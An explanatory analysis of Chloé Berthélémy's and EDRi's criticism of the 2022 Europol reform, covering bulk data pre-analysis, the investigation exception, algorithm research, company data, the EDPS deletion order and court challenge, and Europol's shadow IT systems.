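# Chloé Berthélémy's criticism of Europol's powers over bulk data and algorithms

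## Who is Chloé Berthélémy, and what did the 2022 Europol reform change?

Chloé Berthélémy is a Senior Policy Advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi) in Brussels. She leads its policy work on law enforcement, migration and data protection, which includes police cooperation and the EU's agencies and databases, according to EDRi's *Our team* page. *Chloé Berthélémy*, a CPDP conference biography, describes EDRi as a network of more than 50 non-governmental organisations and experts. EDRi campaigns for human rights in digital matters, mostly by lobbying the EU institutions.

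In 2022 the EU amended the law that governs Europol, its agency for police cooperation, and Berthélémy opposed the change. In her view, the reform legalised practices that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, had found unlawful. It also gave Europol a part in building the algorithms that police forces will use. She believes the reform expanded the agency's powers without a matching increase in control over them.

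All three objections appear in EDRi's *Europol inches closer to increasing its powers despite lacking accountability* (2021), an article that lists her as a contributor. EDRi's *Recommendations on the revision of Europol’s mandate* (2021) contains the longer legal argument. EDRi published this position paper as an organisation, with help from two of its members, IT-Pol Denmark and Statewatch.

### What Europol does, and whose data it may hold

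Europol collects, stores, analyses and exchanges information for national police forces. It has no power of arrest. Its staff may attend searches by national officers and give forensic or technical help, but they may not conduct searches themselves. Europol can ask a national authority to open an investigation, but that authority decides whether to do so.

Europol gets its data mainly from national police forces. EU bodies, non-EU countries and international organisations also send it information, and it collects some from public sources such as the internet.

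The 2016 Europol Regulation limited whose data the agency could hold. Annex II of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) lists the permitted categories: suspects and convicted offenders, people whom police have grounds to think will offend, victims, witnesses, contacts and associates of suspects, and people who can provide information about the crime. Data subject categorisation means assigning each person in a dataset to one of these categories, which also determines which details Europol may keep about them. If a person turns out to belong in a different category, Europol must delete any details that category does not permit.

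The 2016 Europol Regulation let Europol keep data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, their associates and victims, but it had no express provision for sorting through a dataset to find out who fell into them. Suppose that police seize a suspected cocaine dealer's phone, with 400 names in the address book, and send Europol a copy. The owner is a suspect, and his supplier and driver may be too. A man he rings every day may count as an associate if there is good reason to think that the police can learn something about the dealer through him. A shopkeeper he threatened is a victim. Europol had no right to keep data on the remaining 300 or so people, such as his dentist and his plumber, but nobody could identify them without first going through the phone. National forces were sending far larger datasets than this, and an EDPS inquiry that began in 2019 found Europol processing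 data on many people with no link to any crime.

### From draft to law

The Commission presented its draft on 9 December 2020. Home affairs ministers had asked for one a month earlier, after a series of terrorist attacks, and wanted "a strong legal basis for the handling of large datasets". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) mainly argues that a national force cannot find links to crimes abroad by studying its own data, because it lacks the other country's data. Demand for Europol's support was also growing. Its counter-terrorism centre supported 127 operational cases in 2016 and 632 in 2019. EDRi objected to the timing because the first full evaluation of the 2016 Regulation was not due until 2022, so nobody had yet shown that the existing rules were failing.

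On 30 June 2021, Member States agreed their position, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. In October the Parliament backed its negotiating position by 538 votes to 151, with 7 abstentions, as Statewatch reported in *European Parliament ignores fundamental rights concerns in vote on new powers*. Negotiators reached a deal on 1 February 2022. The Parliament approved it on 4 May by 480 votes to 143, with 20 abstentions, and the Council did so on 24 May. The reform entered into force on 28 June 2022 and is still the law, although the Commission proposed a further overhaul in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*, describes that proposal as widening Europol's data powers again.

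After the May vote, the Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, praised an "enhanced system of safeguards" (European Parliament, *Parliament backs giving more powers to Europol, but with supervision*). Berthélémy reacted in EDRi's *Europol's ever-increasing mandate* (2022), a joint press release with Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation. She said the EU was turning its police agency into "a data black hole", able to collect and share data "without much restriction or control".

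The adopted text contains many restrictions, but how much they limit Europol depends on details, several of which changed after EDRi set out most of its detailed criticism in June 2021. The draft would have let Europol itself enter alerts on non-EU nationals in the Schengen Information System, the database that European police use to look for wanted and missing people. EDRi had criticised this power. Under the final text, Europol may only propose such alerts, and Member States decide whether to enter them. Other changes gave Europol more freedom than the draft had.

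### Pre-analysis

Pre-analysis is the step in which Europol would sort the data from the seized phone. Article 18(6a) lets Europol process a dataset temporarily, solely to find out which people in it fall under Annex II. It may do this by checking the new data against the categorised data it already holds. The recitals, the explanatory preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/991 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), rule out any further analysis at this stage. Europol must keep the data functionally separate from its other data and delete whatever fits no category.

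Europol has 18 months to do so. In justified cases it can extend this to at most three years, and it must inform the EDPS but doesn't need permission. The legislators allowed this much time because labels change, and a name that means nothing at first may turn out months later to be a suspect's.

The Commission's draft, which the Council of the European Union circulated to national delegations in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), allowed one year. Any extension needed the EDPS's prior authorisation, but the draft set no outer limit. The final text added a limit and removed the requirement for the EDPS's authorisation.

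The 18 months start when Europol establishes that the data fall within its objectives. Article 18(6) separately gives it up to six months from receipt to decide whether data are relevant to its tasks. If the two periods can follow one another, as the wording seems to permit, Europol could keep the plumber's number for about three and a half years before having to delete it.

### The investigation exception

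Article 18a goes further and lets Europol analyse data on people who fit no category. Europol may do this only if a Member State, the European Public Prosecutor's Office (which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget) or Eurojust (the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors) supplies the data and asks for support in an ongoing, specific criminal investigation. The sender must have authority to process the data in that investigation. Europol must also conclude, and record, that it cannot do the work without data on people outside the categories. It may use the data only for that investigation.

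The exception has no fixed time limit. Europol may process the data for as long as Europol supports the investigation. If the sender asks, Europol may store the data until the court proceedings end, so that others can check how the intelligence was produced. Proceedings in a related case in a second country can extend the storage further. In the example, Europol could keep the whole address book, including the plumber's details, until the dealer's trial ends.

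EDRi wanted the article deleted, but the legislators widened it. The draft covered only operational analysis, meaning analysis in support of a particular case. The final text adds cross-checking, which is the search for matches with other data, "in exceptional and duly justified cases", and it adds Eurojust to the list of senders. It also adds a duty for Europol to send its recorded assessment to the EDPS, but only once Europol's support for the investigation has ended, when the EDPS can still criticise the analysis but can no longer prevent it.

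Non-EU countries may also send such data, and the rules for them were loosened more clearly. The draft allowed this only for countries covered by a formal EU decision or an agreement, and required that the EDPS be told of every case. The final text also lets Europol accept data from countries whose safeguards Europol itself has assessed as appropriate, and says its Data Protection Officer "may, where appropriate" notify the EDPS. Europol must still refuse data whose volume is manifestly disproportionate, or which the country collected in obvious violation of fundamental rights.

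### The research power

Articles 18(2)(e) and 33a allow Europol to process personal data in research and innovation projects, including to train, test and validate algorithms. Europol may also use data that a police force sent for an investigation in these projects, if the force consents. The force may consent in advance and in general terms, and may withdraw its consent at any time.

Europol's Executive Director must authorise each project in advance, after consulting the Data Protection Officer and the new Fundamental Rights Officer. The file must include an assessment of the risk of bias, both in the training data and in the results. Europol must inform the EDPS before the project starts. Staff work on a temporary copy of the data in an isolated environment and must erase it at the end. They may not pass the data on or let the work lead to any measure against the people concerned. Under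 the recitals, Europol may use personal data only where synthetic or anonymous data would not be sufficient, and permission to develop a tool does not include permission to deploy it. The recitals also allow Europol to use data on people outside Annex II for research, because an algorithm trained only on data about suspects may be biased.

Article 33a was much shorter in the draft. It had no consent rule and no role for the two officers, and it required Europol to keep processing logs for one year after a project, rather than the two years in the final text. These changes are real gains for the critics, but the final text also expressly permits research on sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, health or political opinions, where strictly necessary. It also opens the isolated environment to authorised staff of national authorities and some other EU agencies, while the draft limited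 access to Europol staff. Berthélémy's complaint about this power concerns the quality of the police data that go into the algorithms, which these procedural changes do not resolve.

### Data from private companies

Online platforms, telecoms operators, banks and other companies often hold data that matter to police in several countries, or in a country that is hard to identify. Article 26 lets Europol receive such data directly from a company, work out which Member States they concern, and forward them. If Europol can't identify a country, it must erase the data. If it has forwarded them to every country concerned, it must erase its own copy unless one of them sends the data back within four months. If there isn't enough information to identify a country, Europol may tell the company what is missing, and the company may choose to send more. Europol may also ask a Member State to obtain data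 from a company on its territory. The draft already limited such requests to what was necessary; the final text also requires Europol to give reasons, be as precise as possible, and seek the least sensitive data that will suffice.

Article 26a covers "online crisis situations", such as when footage of a recent attack threatens to spread across many platforms at once. Article 26b, which was not in the draft, covers child sexual abuse material. Both articles let Europol send personal data to companies as well as receive it from them, case by case and where strictly necessary.

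Berthélémy objects that Europol could obtain customer data from companies without a judge's approval. A court or an independent authority generally has to approve police requests for such data, and EDRi warned in the 2021 article to which she contributed that direct dealings between Europol and companies would bypass that review. In its position paper, EDRi argued that a disclosure cannot be both voluntary for the company and "necessary" in the sense that EU fundamental rights law demands. It added that companies cannot reliably judge whether lawyer–client privilege protects a message, and that national forces might route their data collection through Europol to avoid what they regard as red tape. EDRi wanted Europol to receive company data only after a national authority had obtained them under its own law. The final text partly meets this demand. When Europol asks a Member State for company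 data, the national authorities decide under national law, with whatever judicial approval that law requires. A company that volunteers data must have a lawful ground for doing so, but Berthélémy's objection still applies because no judge reviews the disclosure first.

### The Fundamental Rights Officer and the older data

Parliament and Council agreed to create a Fundamental Rights Officer to balance these powers. Under Article 41c, the officer monitors Europol's respect for fundamental rights, gives advice "without impeding or delaying" the agency's activities, and takes no instructions. But the officer reports to Europol's own Executive Director and cannot stop any of its activities. The joint press release with Fair Trials complained that Europol would fill the post from its own staff. The final text says the officer "may be" an existing member of staff, which allows an outside appointment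 but does not require one.

Transitional Articles 74a and 74b allowed Europol to keep using data it had received before 28 June 2022, even though the EDPS had ordered it in January 2022 to delete data of this kind. Europol could use the data under the investigation exception if the sender confirmed by 29 September 2022 that its investigation was still running and asked for support. Alternatively, Europol could put the data through pre-analysis for up to 18 months from receipt, or up to three years with the EDPS's authorisation.

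## What was the dispute over the data Europol kept, and where does it stand?

The dispute began inside Europol on 15 February 2019, when the agency's data protection officer, Daniel Drewer, warned its three deputy directors that analysts were working on huge amounts of personal data without the safeguards the law required. Executive Director Catherine De Bolle passed his findings to the EDPS on 1 April, and the EDPS opened an inquiry that month. Drewer's report stayed out of public view until May 2026, when Fotiadis, Zandonini and colleagues described it in *They protect the law while breaking it*. In the meantime, the public argument was about the narrower question of how long Europol could keep data it had not yet sorted into the permitted categories.

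### The admonishment and the order

The EDPS admonished Europol on 17 September 2020. An admonishment is a formal reprimand without a penalty, and the EDPS had never issued one before. Later that month the EDPS (2020) explained it to the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG), the members of the European and national parliaments who oversee Europol. The problem was "structural" because it came from the way Europol and national forces normally worked together. The forces sent datasets too large for Europol to process as the Regulation required, and Europol kept them for the whole criminal investigation, which could take years. National forces may generally hold data on more kinds of people than Europol may, so a force could lawfully hold a dataset that Europol had no right to keep in full.

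Riehle (2020), in *EDPS*, reported that the decision rested on data minimisation, the principle that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. If Europol receives a cocaine dealer's address book, for example, it needs the supplier's number but not the plumber's, and it holds both until it has sorted the entries.

Europol responded by moving unsorted datasets into a separate, secure environment to make it less likely that analysts would use them or other police forces would receive them. The EDPS accepted that this reduced the risk to the people concerned. But according to DIGIT, a technology news site, Europol had still not set a limit on how long it would keep the data, although the EDPS had asked it to. This raised a second principle, storage limitation, which allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires.

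On 3 January 2022 the EDPS therefore set the limit itself. In its published answers to questions about the order, the EDPS (2022) conceded that Europol could not tell at once who in a large dataset had a link to crime. It allowed Europol no more time than it judged the sorting needed, so Europol had to categorise the data subjects in any dataset that arrived from 4 January 2022 onwards within six months of arrival. For older datasets, the EDPS allowed twelve months, until January 2023, because the backlog would take longer to clear. Europol had to erase whatever it had not categorised by then, and to report on its progress every three months for a year.

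So the order let Europol keep the data on every suspect, associate, witness or victim it identified in time. The EDPS was concerned that police across the EU could wrongly connect the other people in the data with a crime. There may have been a great many of them. The Guardian reported in January 2022 that Europol held at least 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) of data, though nobody has published a count of the people in it.

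### The reply from Europol and the Commission

Europol and Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, replied that the order put investigations at risk. Europol pointed out that its analysis often takes longer than six months, as do the police investigations it supports. Johansson argued that police need enough time to analyse data they have lawfully received.

The EDPS had considered this objection and thought six months long enough for Europol to extract any critical data. It applied the same limit to every dataset, which seems to me the weakest part of the order. A terrorism inquiry with thousands of seized devices is a bigger job than one dealer's phone. But deletion at Europol does not destroy the evidence, since the national force normally still has its own copy. Europol does lose the chance to compare that copy with other countries' data, which is the main reason for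 sending it to Europol.

### How the legislators rescued the older data

The Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the reform when the EDPS issued its order. As Agence Europe reported, Member States regarded the data as crucial to their investigations, and the French Presidency of the Council prepared a legal way to keep them. This led to Articles 74a and 74b.

Article 74a extended the investigation exception to the older data. The national force first had to ask Europol for support and confirm that its case was still open and that it was authorised to process the case data. Europol then had to conclude, as with new data, that it could not help without the uncategorised material.

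If the force did not ask, Europol could fall back on pre-analysis under Article 74b. The limits of 18 months, or three years with the EDPS's authorisation, run from the day the data arrived, so the effect of Article 74b depends heavily on the age of the dataset:

| Europol received the data in | Deadline under the order | Deadline under Article 74b | Article 74b with EDPS authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
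| March 2019 | January 2023 | Already past in June 2022 | Already past in June 2022 |
| March 2021 | January 2023 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| March 2022 | September 2022 | September 2023 | March 2025 |

Article 74b gave Europol no extra time for the oldest data, and less time than the order did for data from early 2021, unless the EDPS agreed to more. Article 74a was the provision that mattered for the backlog, because it has no end date and gives the EDPS no say. Under it, a national force whose case was still open could keep even a dataset from 2019 at Europol.

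### Did the reform legalise unlawful conduct?

Berthélémy's charge that the reform legalised unlawful practices predates Articles 74a and 74b. A 2021 EDRi article to which she contributed made it against the Commission's draft, which appeared less than three months after the EDPS admonished Europol and proposed to allow much of what the EDPS had just criticised. The charge then concerned data that Europol would receive in future. Articles 74a and 74b extended it to data that the EDPS had already told Europol to sort or erase.

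In *Breyer on Europol lawsuit*, Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and a substitute member of the JPSG, accused the EU of trying to "retroactively legalise" data that Europol had illegally collected on people under no suspicion, including mobile phone and air passenger data.

A legislature may change a rule it finds unworkable. The 2016 Regulation set no period for sorting a dataset, so the EDPS had to choose one. Whether Europol should have six months or eighteen is a policy question, and elected legislators are entitled to disagree with a supervisor about it. The word "retroactive" is also slightly inaccurate, because the two articles govern what Europol could do with the old data after 28 June 2022. They do not declare that holding the data before then was lawful, and the EDPS's findings of a breach still stand.

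I think this answer works well for future data and much less well for Article 74a. When the plumber's number reached Europol, the law did not allow the agency to keep it. An independent authority then set a date for its deletion, and the legislators intervened six months before that date. They could have applied the longer periods only to new data and left Europol to finish sorting the backlog by January 2023. Some live investigations would then have lost part of their data, which is what the Member States feared. But if legislators can override an order before its deadline, Europol has less reason to act quickly on the next one.

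### The EDPS goes to court

In September 2022 the EDPS asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul Articles 74a and 74b. It argued that the Parliament and the Council had infringed its independence and supervisory powers, according to *General Court*, a report in the European criminal law journal eucrim.

On 6 September 2023 the General Court dismissed the case, T-578/22, as inadmissible, without ruling on that argument. Under the EU treaties, Member States, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission may challenge any EU law, but most others must first show that the law directly affects their own legal position. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023) that the two articles did not directly affect the EDPS's legal position.

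The EDPS appealed to the Court of Justice in case C-698/23 P. Its two main grounds, as Riehle describes them in *AG*, were its right to an effective remedy and institutional balance, the principle that each EU body must respect the powers of the others. On the second ground, the EDPS relied on a 1990 judgment, *Parliament v Council*, to seek the same treatment as the Parliament. In that case, the Court let the Parliament sue to defend its own powers, even though the treaty at the time did not list it among the institutions that could bring such a case.

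On 8 May 2025, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona advised the Court in the appeal that the EDPS did have a right to sue (*Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona*, 2025). The Court often follows such opinions, but they do not bind it.

The Court ruled against the EDPS on 17 November 2026, according to the CDE Universitat de València (2026), a European documentation centre. Baldari (2026) reports in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* that the judges stressed that the EDPS is not a "constitutional organ" of the EU and so has a limited mandate. The EDPS differs in this respect from the Parliament of 1990, which was one of the institutions the treaty itself had set up.

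Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, explains that the Court found the EDPS had not formally lost any of its powers, so the change in the law did not directly affect its legal position. Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital-rights site, objects that the EDPS had complained about legislators making one of its decisions useless in practice, not about losing formal powers. His headline, that the ruling makes the EDPS meaningless, goes too far, because the EDPS can still investigate Europol and order it to delete data. However, it cannot ask the courts to protect such an order from the legislators.

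The Court did not decide whether Articles 74a and 74b are lawful, or whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights. More than four years after the reform, no court has ruled on the charge of retroactive legalisation. A person whose data Europol kept could still raise the question, for instance by complaining to the EDPS and then challenging its decision in court, but they would first have to find out that Europol had their data.

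### The Computer Forensic Network

In May 2026 three newsrooms, CORRECTIV in Germany, Solomon in Greece and Computer Weekly in Britain, published a joint investigation into the systems that had held the data. It focused mainly on the Computer Forensic Network, which Europol set up in 2012 to take in material from seized devices, filter it and link it to particular investigations. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, national forces sent Europol far more data, and much of it went into this network. The data included phone logs of people who had merely been near the Bataclan concert hall, where gunmen killed many of the victims.

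CORRECTIV's *They protect the law while breaking it* reports that by 2019 the network held at least 2,000 terabytes, almost 420 times as much as Europol's main criminal databases. Drewer reported that it held 99% of Europol's operational data. Analysts were using it for more than filtering files, and Drewer wrote that it had become "the environment of choice for all possible forms of crime analysis".

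The 99% is a share of storage, which is a poor guide to the share of people, because a copy of one hard drive full of video takes up more space than a very large number of database entries. Drewer also counted records in a sample of Europol's projects and found a smaller but still wide gap, with nearly 25 million records in the network and 1.2 million in the main system for non-forensic work.

An internal security review in early 2019 listed 32 concerns, nine of them serious. Europol did not properly log what administrators did, manage passwords or restrict which software staff could install. Many users seemed to have administrator rights, which let a person alter files and delete the log entries that would reveal the change. Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, told Fotiadis and colleagues that courts might have to reject evidence if someone had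 changed it without authorisation. The reporters did not show that anyone had done so, but Europol could not readily rule it out because its logs were poor.

These faults are separate from the issue that legislators settled in 2022. The reform gave Europol more time to sort data and more freedom to use them, but the agency still had to keep them secure and record who opened them. Members of the European Parliament voted on the reform without having seen Drewer's report.

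Europol rejects much of this account. It says it told the EDPS about the network in 2019 "in the interest of full transparency", only authorised staff had access, and a policy with rules on access and logging had applied since 2012. It has also been working on a replacement since 2019. The disclosure counts in Europol's favour, since the EDPS's inquiry began with it. The policy is a weaker defence, because Europol's own reviewers found in 2019 that the controls were missing in practice.

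Europol has made progress since then, but slowly. In late 2023 the EDPS found that it still could not always establish whether someone had opened or changed a particular piece of data. By February 2026, when the EDPS told the JPSG that it would stop monitoring the network, Europol had carried out 135 of the EDPS's 150 recommendations. The other 15 concerned "issues of particular importance", including basic security safeguards.

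### The "Pressure Cooker" and the new inquiry

The journalists also described a second system, which staff called the "Pressure Cooker". Europol's unit for terrorist content online had set it up to gather material from the internet, and ran it without the IT department. In a 2019 email, IT staff told the unit that its system was "prepared in emergency mode" and was not the one the department had planned. In October 2022 an employee warned senior officials that the EDPS might soon learn of the "irregular situation", and added that IT staff had repeatedly asked for the system's removal.

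Europol says it hid nothing and that "Pressure Cooker" was just an internal name for its Internet Facing Operational Environment, which it says complies with EU law. The EDPS says nobody told it about the system during the inquiry that began in 2019. It first saw the name in Europol's IT plan for 2022, which used it for a proposed system, not one already in use.

The emails are good evidence that the system existed by 2019 and that Europol's IT staff thought it irregular. The evidence that analysts used it to get round the law is weaker, because it comes mainly from former officials who spoke anonymously. In 2025, Europol consulted the EDPS on a system called the "Quick Response Area", which it presented as new. One of the anonymous sources claims it was an attempt to make the Pressure Cooker official. The EDPS warned that it could become "a full-fledged parallel environment" to the agency's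 regular systems.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EDPS, told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that the 2020 admonishment and 2022 order were connected with the platforms the journalists had identified. He added that the journalists had raised new points, which he would follow up, as Computer Weekly reported in *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over shadow IT*. Several MEPs wanted to halt the plans to expand Europol until there had been an investigation. The Commission still published the 2026 proposal the following month.

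In July three activists asked the EDPS to ban the unlawful processing. One was Frank van der Linde, a Dutch campaigner whose data had passed through the Pressure Cooker, according to a former senior official cited in Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on unlawful Europol processing of personal data*. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reported that the EDPS had opened a fact-finding inquiry into both systems by early November. The EDPS is still examining the evidence to decide whether to take further action, and has not found any new breach by Europol.

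## Why does she object to bulk data analysis, and has the exception stayed an exception?

Berthélémy's objection begins with how police collect data before sending it to Europol. In *How Europol's reform enables 'NSA-style' surveillance operations*, Berthélémy (2021) described three operations against encrypted phone services. French and Dutch police infiltrated EncroChat in 2020 and collected more than 100 million messages. Belgian and Dutch police broke into Sky ECC and collected up to a billion. The FBI built its own service, ANOM, and tricked people into using it. She argued that when police take over a whole platform, they get everyone's data, including that of people with no link to crime. They then have to search terabytes of messages for suspects, and forces that lack the software and expertise turn to Europol.

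Her article, first published on the news site Euractiv, is short and polemical. Most of the legal reasoning is in EDRi's position paper, published three weeks earlier, on 10 June 2021.

### From bulk collection to bulk analysis

EDRi conceded that pre-analysis on its own could help Europol stay within the law, because the agency must delete any data that fits no permitted category. But EDRi worried about incentives. A police force that hacks an entire network has no particular reason to suspect most of the users. If it can hand all the data to Europol, and Europol can search it for people who fit a category, the search provides the grounds for suspicion that the police lacked when they collected the data.

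The same thing can happen on a small scale with the cocaine dealer's phone. If the plumber's number also turns up in a Spanish trafficking case, Europol may decide that he is a contact of two suspects and keep his details. The link could be a valuable lead, or he could just have done plumbing work for both suspects.

EDRi also cited the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which requires a law that lets authorities collect personal data to set objective criteria connecting the data with the purpose and to limit collection to what is strictly necessary. In EDRi's reading, rules on later access or deletion cannot make up for a lack of limits on collection. The Commission's draft set no conditions on how police had obtained a dataset before sending it for pre-analysis. EDRi wanted Europol to accept large datasets only if the original collection had adequate safeguards.

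One possible answer is that national law governs collection, so Europol should be able to rely on the national judge who approved it. This works quite well for the dealer's phone, since the police had grounds to suspect its owner, but less well for a hacked network, where the judge may have approved the operation without knowing who the users were.

EDRi made two other points about the investigation exception, which lets Europol analyse data on people outside the permitted categories. Europol decides whether it needs such data for a case, and EDRi found it "hard to imagine" that the agency would rule against its own operational interests. EDRi also doubted that the cases would be rare. Europol had written in its annual report for 2019 that "big data dumps of multiple terabytes per investigation" were becoming standard procedure. If large, unsorted deliveries were already normal, EDRi reasoned,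 an exception designed for them would become normal too. The Commission had published no count of such deliveries that could have confirmed or refuted this.

### What EncroChat can and cannot prove

The Commission cited the case of EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones and a messaging service, as proof that Europol needed to process large datasets. EDRi used the same case to argue the opposite.

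The French authorities estimated that at least 90% of EncroChat's customers had links to organised crime. EDRi replied that, if so, police had infringed the privacy of up to 6,000 people who might have had none. That figure implies about 60,000 users:

60,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 6,000

If those 6,000 people wrote as often as everyone else, about 10 million of the 100 million messages were theirs.

The calculation gives an upper limit, and only if the French estimate is right. The limit would be 3,000 people at 95% and 12,000 at 80%. The estimate came from authorities who had to defend the operation and so had an interest in a high figure. It also measures links to organised crime rather than guilt, so some of the 6,000 may have committed other crimes, and some of the 54,000 may have had only a loose connection to a criminal. The calculation also leaves out people who never owned an EncroChat phone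 but whose names, photos or addresses appeared in the messages.

Arrests can't settle the question either. Europol later reported more than 6,500 arrests and almost €900 million in seized assets. The number of arrests equals about 11% of the 60,000 users, but police may never have identified many of the users, and some of the people they arrested may not have been users.

EDRi's better point is that the police could not have known before the hack what share of EncroChat's users were criminals, because the users were largely anonymous. Even if 90% was correct, it would not show that police had good grounds beforehand if they only arrived at the figure afterwards.

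Some EncroChat users had a professional duty of secrecy. EDRi cited a Swedish report that lawyers had used the network, and an article by the investigative journalist Rebecca Tidy, who had occasionally used it to talk to people who wanted to stay anonymous. National laws often protect messages between lawyers and clients, or between journalists and sources, but police who copy a whole network copy these messages too. Sorting people into categories does not necessarily remove the protected messages, since a suspect's lawyer could count as one of his contacts. Berthélémy therefore saw a threat to fair trials and press freedom as well as to privacy. The examples show that the problem was real, but not how many protected messages police obtained.

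The French and Dutch operation also reached phones in other countries, whose laws might not have allowed it. Europol then analysed the messages and passed them on, so some police forces may have received evidence that they could not lawfully have collected at home. EDRi feared "forum shopping", in which police run an intrusive operation from whichever country has the most permissive law and use Europol to distribute the results.

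EDRi had some evidence of legal trouble. David Anderson, a senior British lawyer, had advised prosecutors that "the arguments for unlawfulness are formidable", and found it striking that the EncroChat warrant did not identify a single user. A Swedish appeal court had overturned a conviction because of "ambiguities" in the EncroChat evidence. But Anderson's advice concerned British law, and one Swedish judgment does not establish a pattern. France could also have sent the messages directly to each country concerned. Europol makes this kind of sharing faster and easier, but excluding it would not have solved the problem.

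### Is this "NSA-style" surveillance?

Berthélémy wrote that Europol's new powers resembled the methods of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and could "obliterate any presumption of innocence". EDRi's paper also uses the phrase "NSA-style".

In an ordinary investigation, police suspect someone and then obtain that person's data. With EncroChat, they obtained every user's data and then looked for suspects, as an intelligence agency does when it searches communications in bulk. In both cases, data can also pass between countries and escape the safeguards of the country where the person lives.

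The comparison with the NSA is misleading about Europol's own role. The NSA intercepts communications itself, for intelligence purposes, and needs no crime to investigate, whereas Europol cannot hack a network or tap a phone. Pre-analysis allows Europol only to sort people into categories, and the investigation exception requires a specific criminal case. The comparison fits the French and Dutch hack much better than it fits Europol's work on the results. The claim about the presumption of innocence is also too strong, because Europol cannot charge anyone, and having a number in a dataset does not put a person on trial.

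### The Commission's case for bulk analysis

The European Commission's main argument is that the old rules required Europol to work in an impossible order. According to its *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025), Europol had to sort people into categories before using their data for an investigation, and even before comparing it with other data. But Europol often needs that comparison to tell whether someone is an accomplice or has no involvement in the crime.

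Seized material can also amount to terabytes of audio, video and machine-generated files, which some national forces lack the tools to search. Those forces do not have to sort everything themselves, since EU law requires them to distinguish between suspects, victims and others only "as far as possible".

In a questionnaire reply reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), one Member State said that a Europol analyst needs three working days to process one seized phone, and that a large investigation often involves 100 phones from a single country. Those phones would take one analyst 300 working days, which is more than a year's work. But ten analysts could process them in six weeks, so the example is a good argument against immediate sorting but a weaker one for allowing 18 months.

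EDRi proposed instead that national forces sort the data and send only what Europol was allowed to hold, with each person's category marked. If Europol found anything else in a dataset, it would stop work, tell the sender and delete the whole dataset. In the case of the dealer's phone, Europol would lose the supplier's number because the dentist's was in the same address book. The proposal would also leave the sorting to the forces least able to do it.

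The Commission therefore has the stronger argument on ordinary seized devices, where some pre-analysis seems unavoidable. Its case is weaker for hacked networks, because EDRi objects that police should not have had much of that data in the first place, and careful sorting doesn't address that objection. The 2022 reform applies the same pre-analysis rules to both. EDRi also proposed a condition on how national police collected the data, which would have separated the two cases without making Europol delete the dealer's address book.

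### How often has Europol used the new powers?

The Commission had to evaluate the reform after three years. Its findings, published in December 2025, allow a first test of EDRi's prediction.

| Deliveries from Member States | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Without categories, for pre-analysis | 653 | 597 |
| Share of all deliveries that Europol accepted | 0.85% | 0.71% |
| Under the investigation exception | 0 | 2 |

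All 26 Member States that take part in Europol sent data for pre-analysis. The two deliveries under the investigation exception belonged to a single project with two Member States. EDRi was wrong on this count, because Europol had used the exception once in the three years after the reform.

The exception has stayed rare at least partly because the supervisor, the EDPS, read it narrowly. The European Commission's own staff document points to this explanation, although the Commission treats the low use as a sign of restraint. In November 2022 the EDPS advised that the exception was for extraordinary operations, such as those against EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM. Even after analysts have sorted the people in such a dataset into categories, they may not move the data into Europol's main analysis system. This makes the exception unattractive to police, who want to find links with other cases.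 One Member State found the low use "quite strange", as it had expected a flexible tool for big investigations.

Pre-analysis has been more common, but it did not grow as EDRi's argument about incentives would suggest. According to the Commission, the number of unsorted deliveries was about the same as before the reform, and it fell by 8.5% in 2024. This is only weak evidence against EDRi, because any incentive may already have existed before the reform. Police hacked EncroChat two years earlier, when Europol was already analysing such data.

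The table also counts deliveries rather than people or gigabytes. One delivery may be a short contact list and another a copy of an entire messaging network, so less than 1% of deliveries could contain most of the data. The table leaves out the older datasets that legislators let Europol keep in 2022. The count also depends on when data is considered sorted. In some cases, national judges had decided that everyone in a dataset had a connection to the crime, so Member States considered the data sorted. Europol was stricter and treated it as possibly unsorted. If Europol adopted the Member States' view, the statistics could exclude whole networks because every user would already be labelled as connected to the crime.

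The Commission had little to report about the reform's results. Member States gave it examples of successful investigations but no statistics. Two of the examples were EncroChat and Sky ECC, which police had infiltrated before the reform. They are good evidence that bulk analysis can help solve crimes, but they do little to show that the police needed a new law. One Member State said that it had no particular problems before the EDPS intervened, and that the reform had not drastically changed its ability to send data.

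Europol kept to the 18-month limit for sorting data and had not needed the extension to three years. This counts in its favour, but by mid-2025 the limit had expired only for data received up to about the end of 2023.

The Commission found no evidence that the new tasks had harmed fundamental rights, but it did not look where harm would be easiest to find. It relied mainly on Europol's own reports, meetings with Europol staff and a short questionnaire to Member States, along with some unsolicited comments. Europol's Fundamental Rights Officer had reported no violations in two years, but the reason given was that nobody had complained, and people rarely complain about data they don't know Europol has. The only critic the Commission quotes on this is the Meijers Committee, a Dutch non-governmental organisation, which saw "a significant chance" that Europol was paying too little attention to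 the distinction between categories of people.

### From exception to normal practice?

In 2025 the Parliament and the Council amended the Europol Regulation to strengthen the agency's work against migrant smuggling and human trafficking, after Member States' ambassadors endorsed a compromise on 8 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chair of the European Parliament LIBE Committee* (2025). Biometric Update's *EU watchdog* reported that the EDPS had questioned how the original proposal would affect migrants' biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images.

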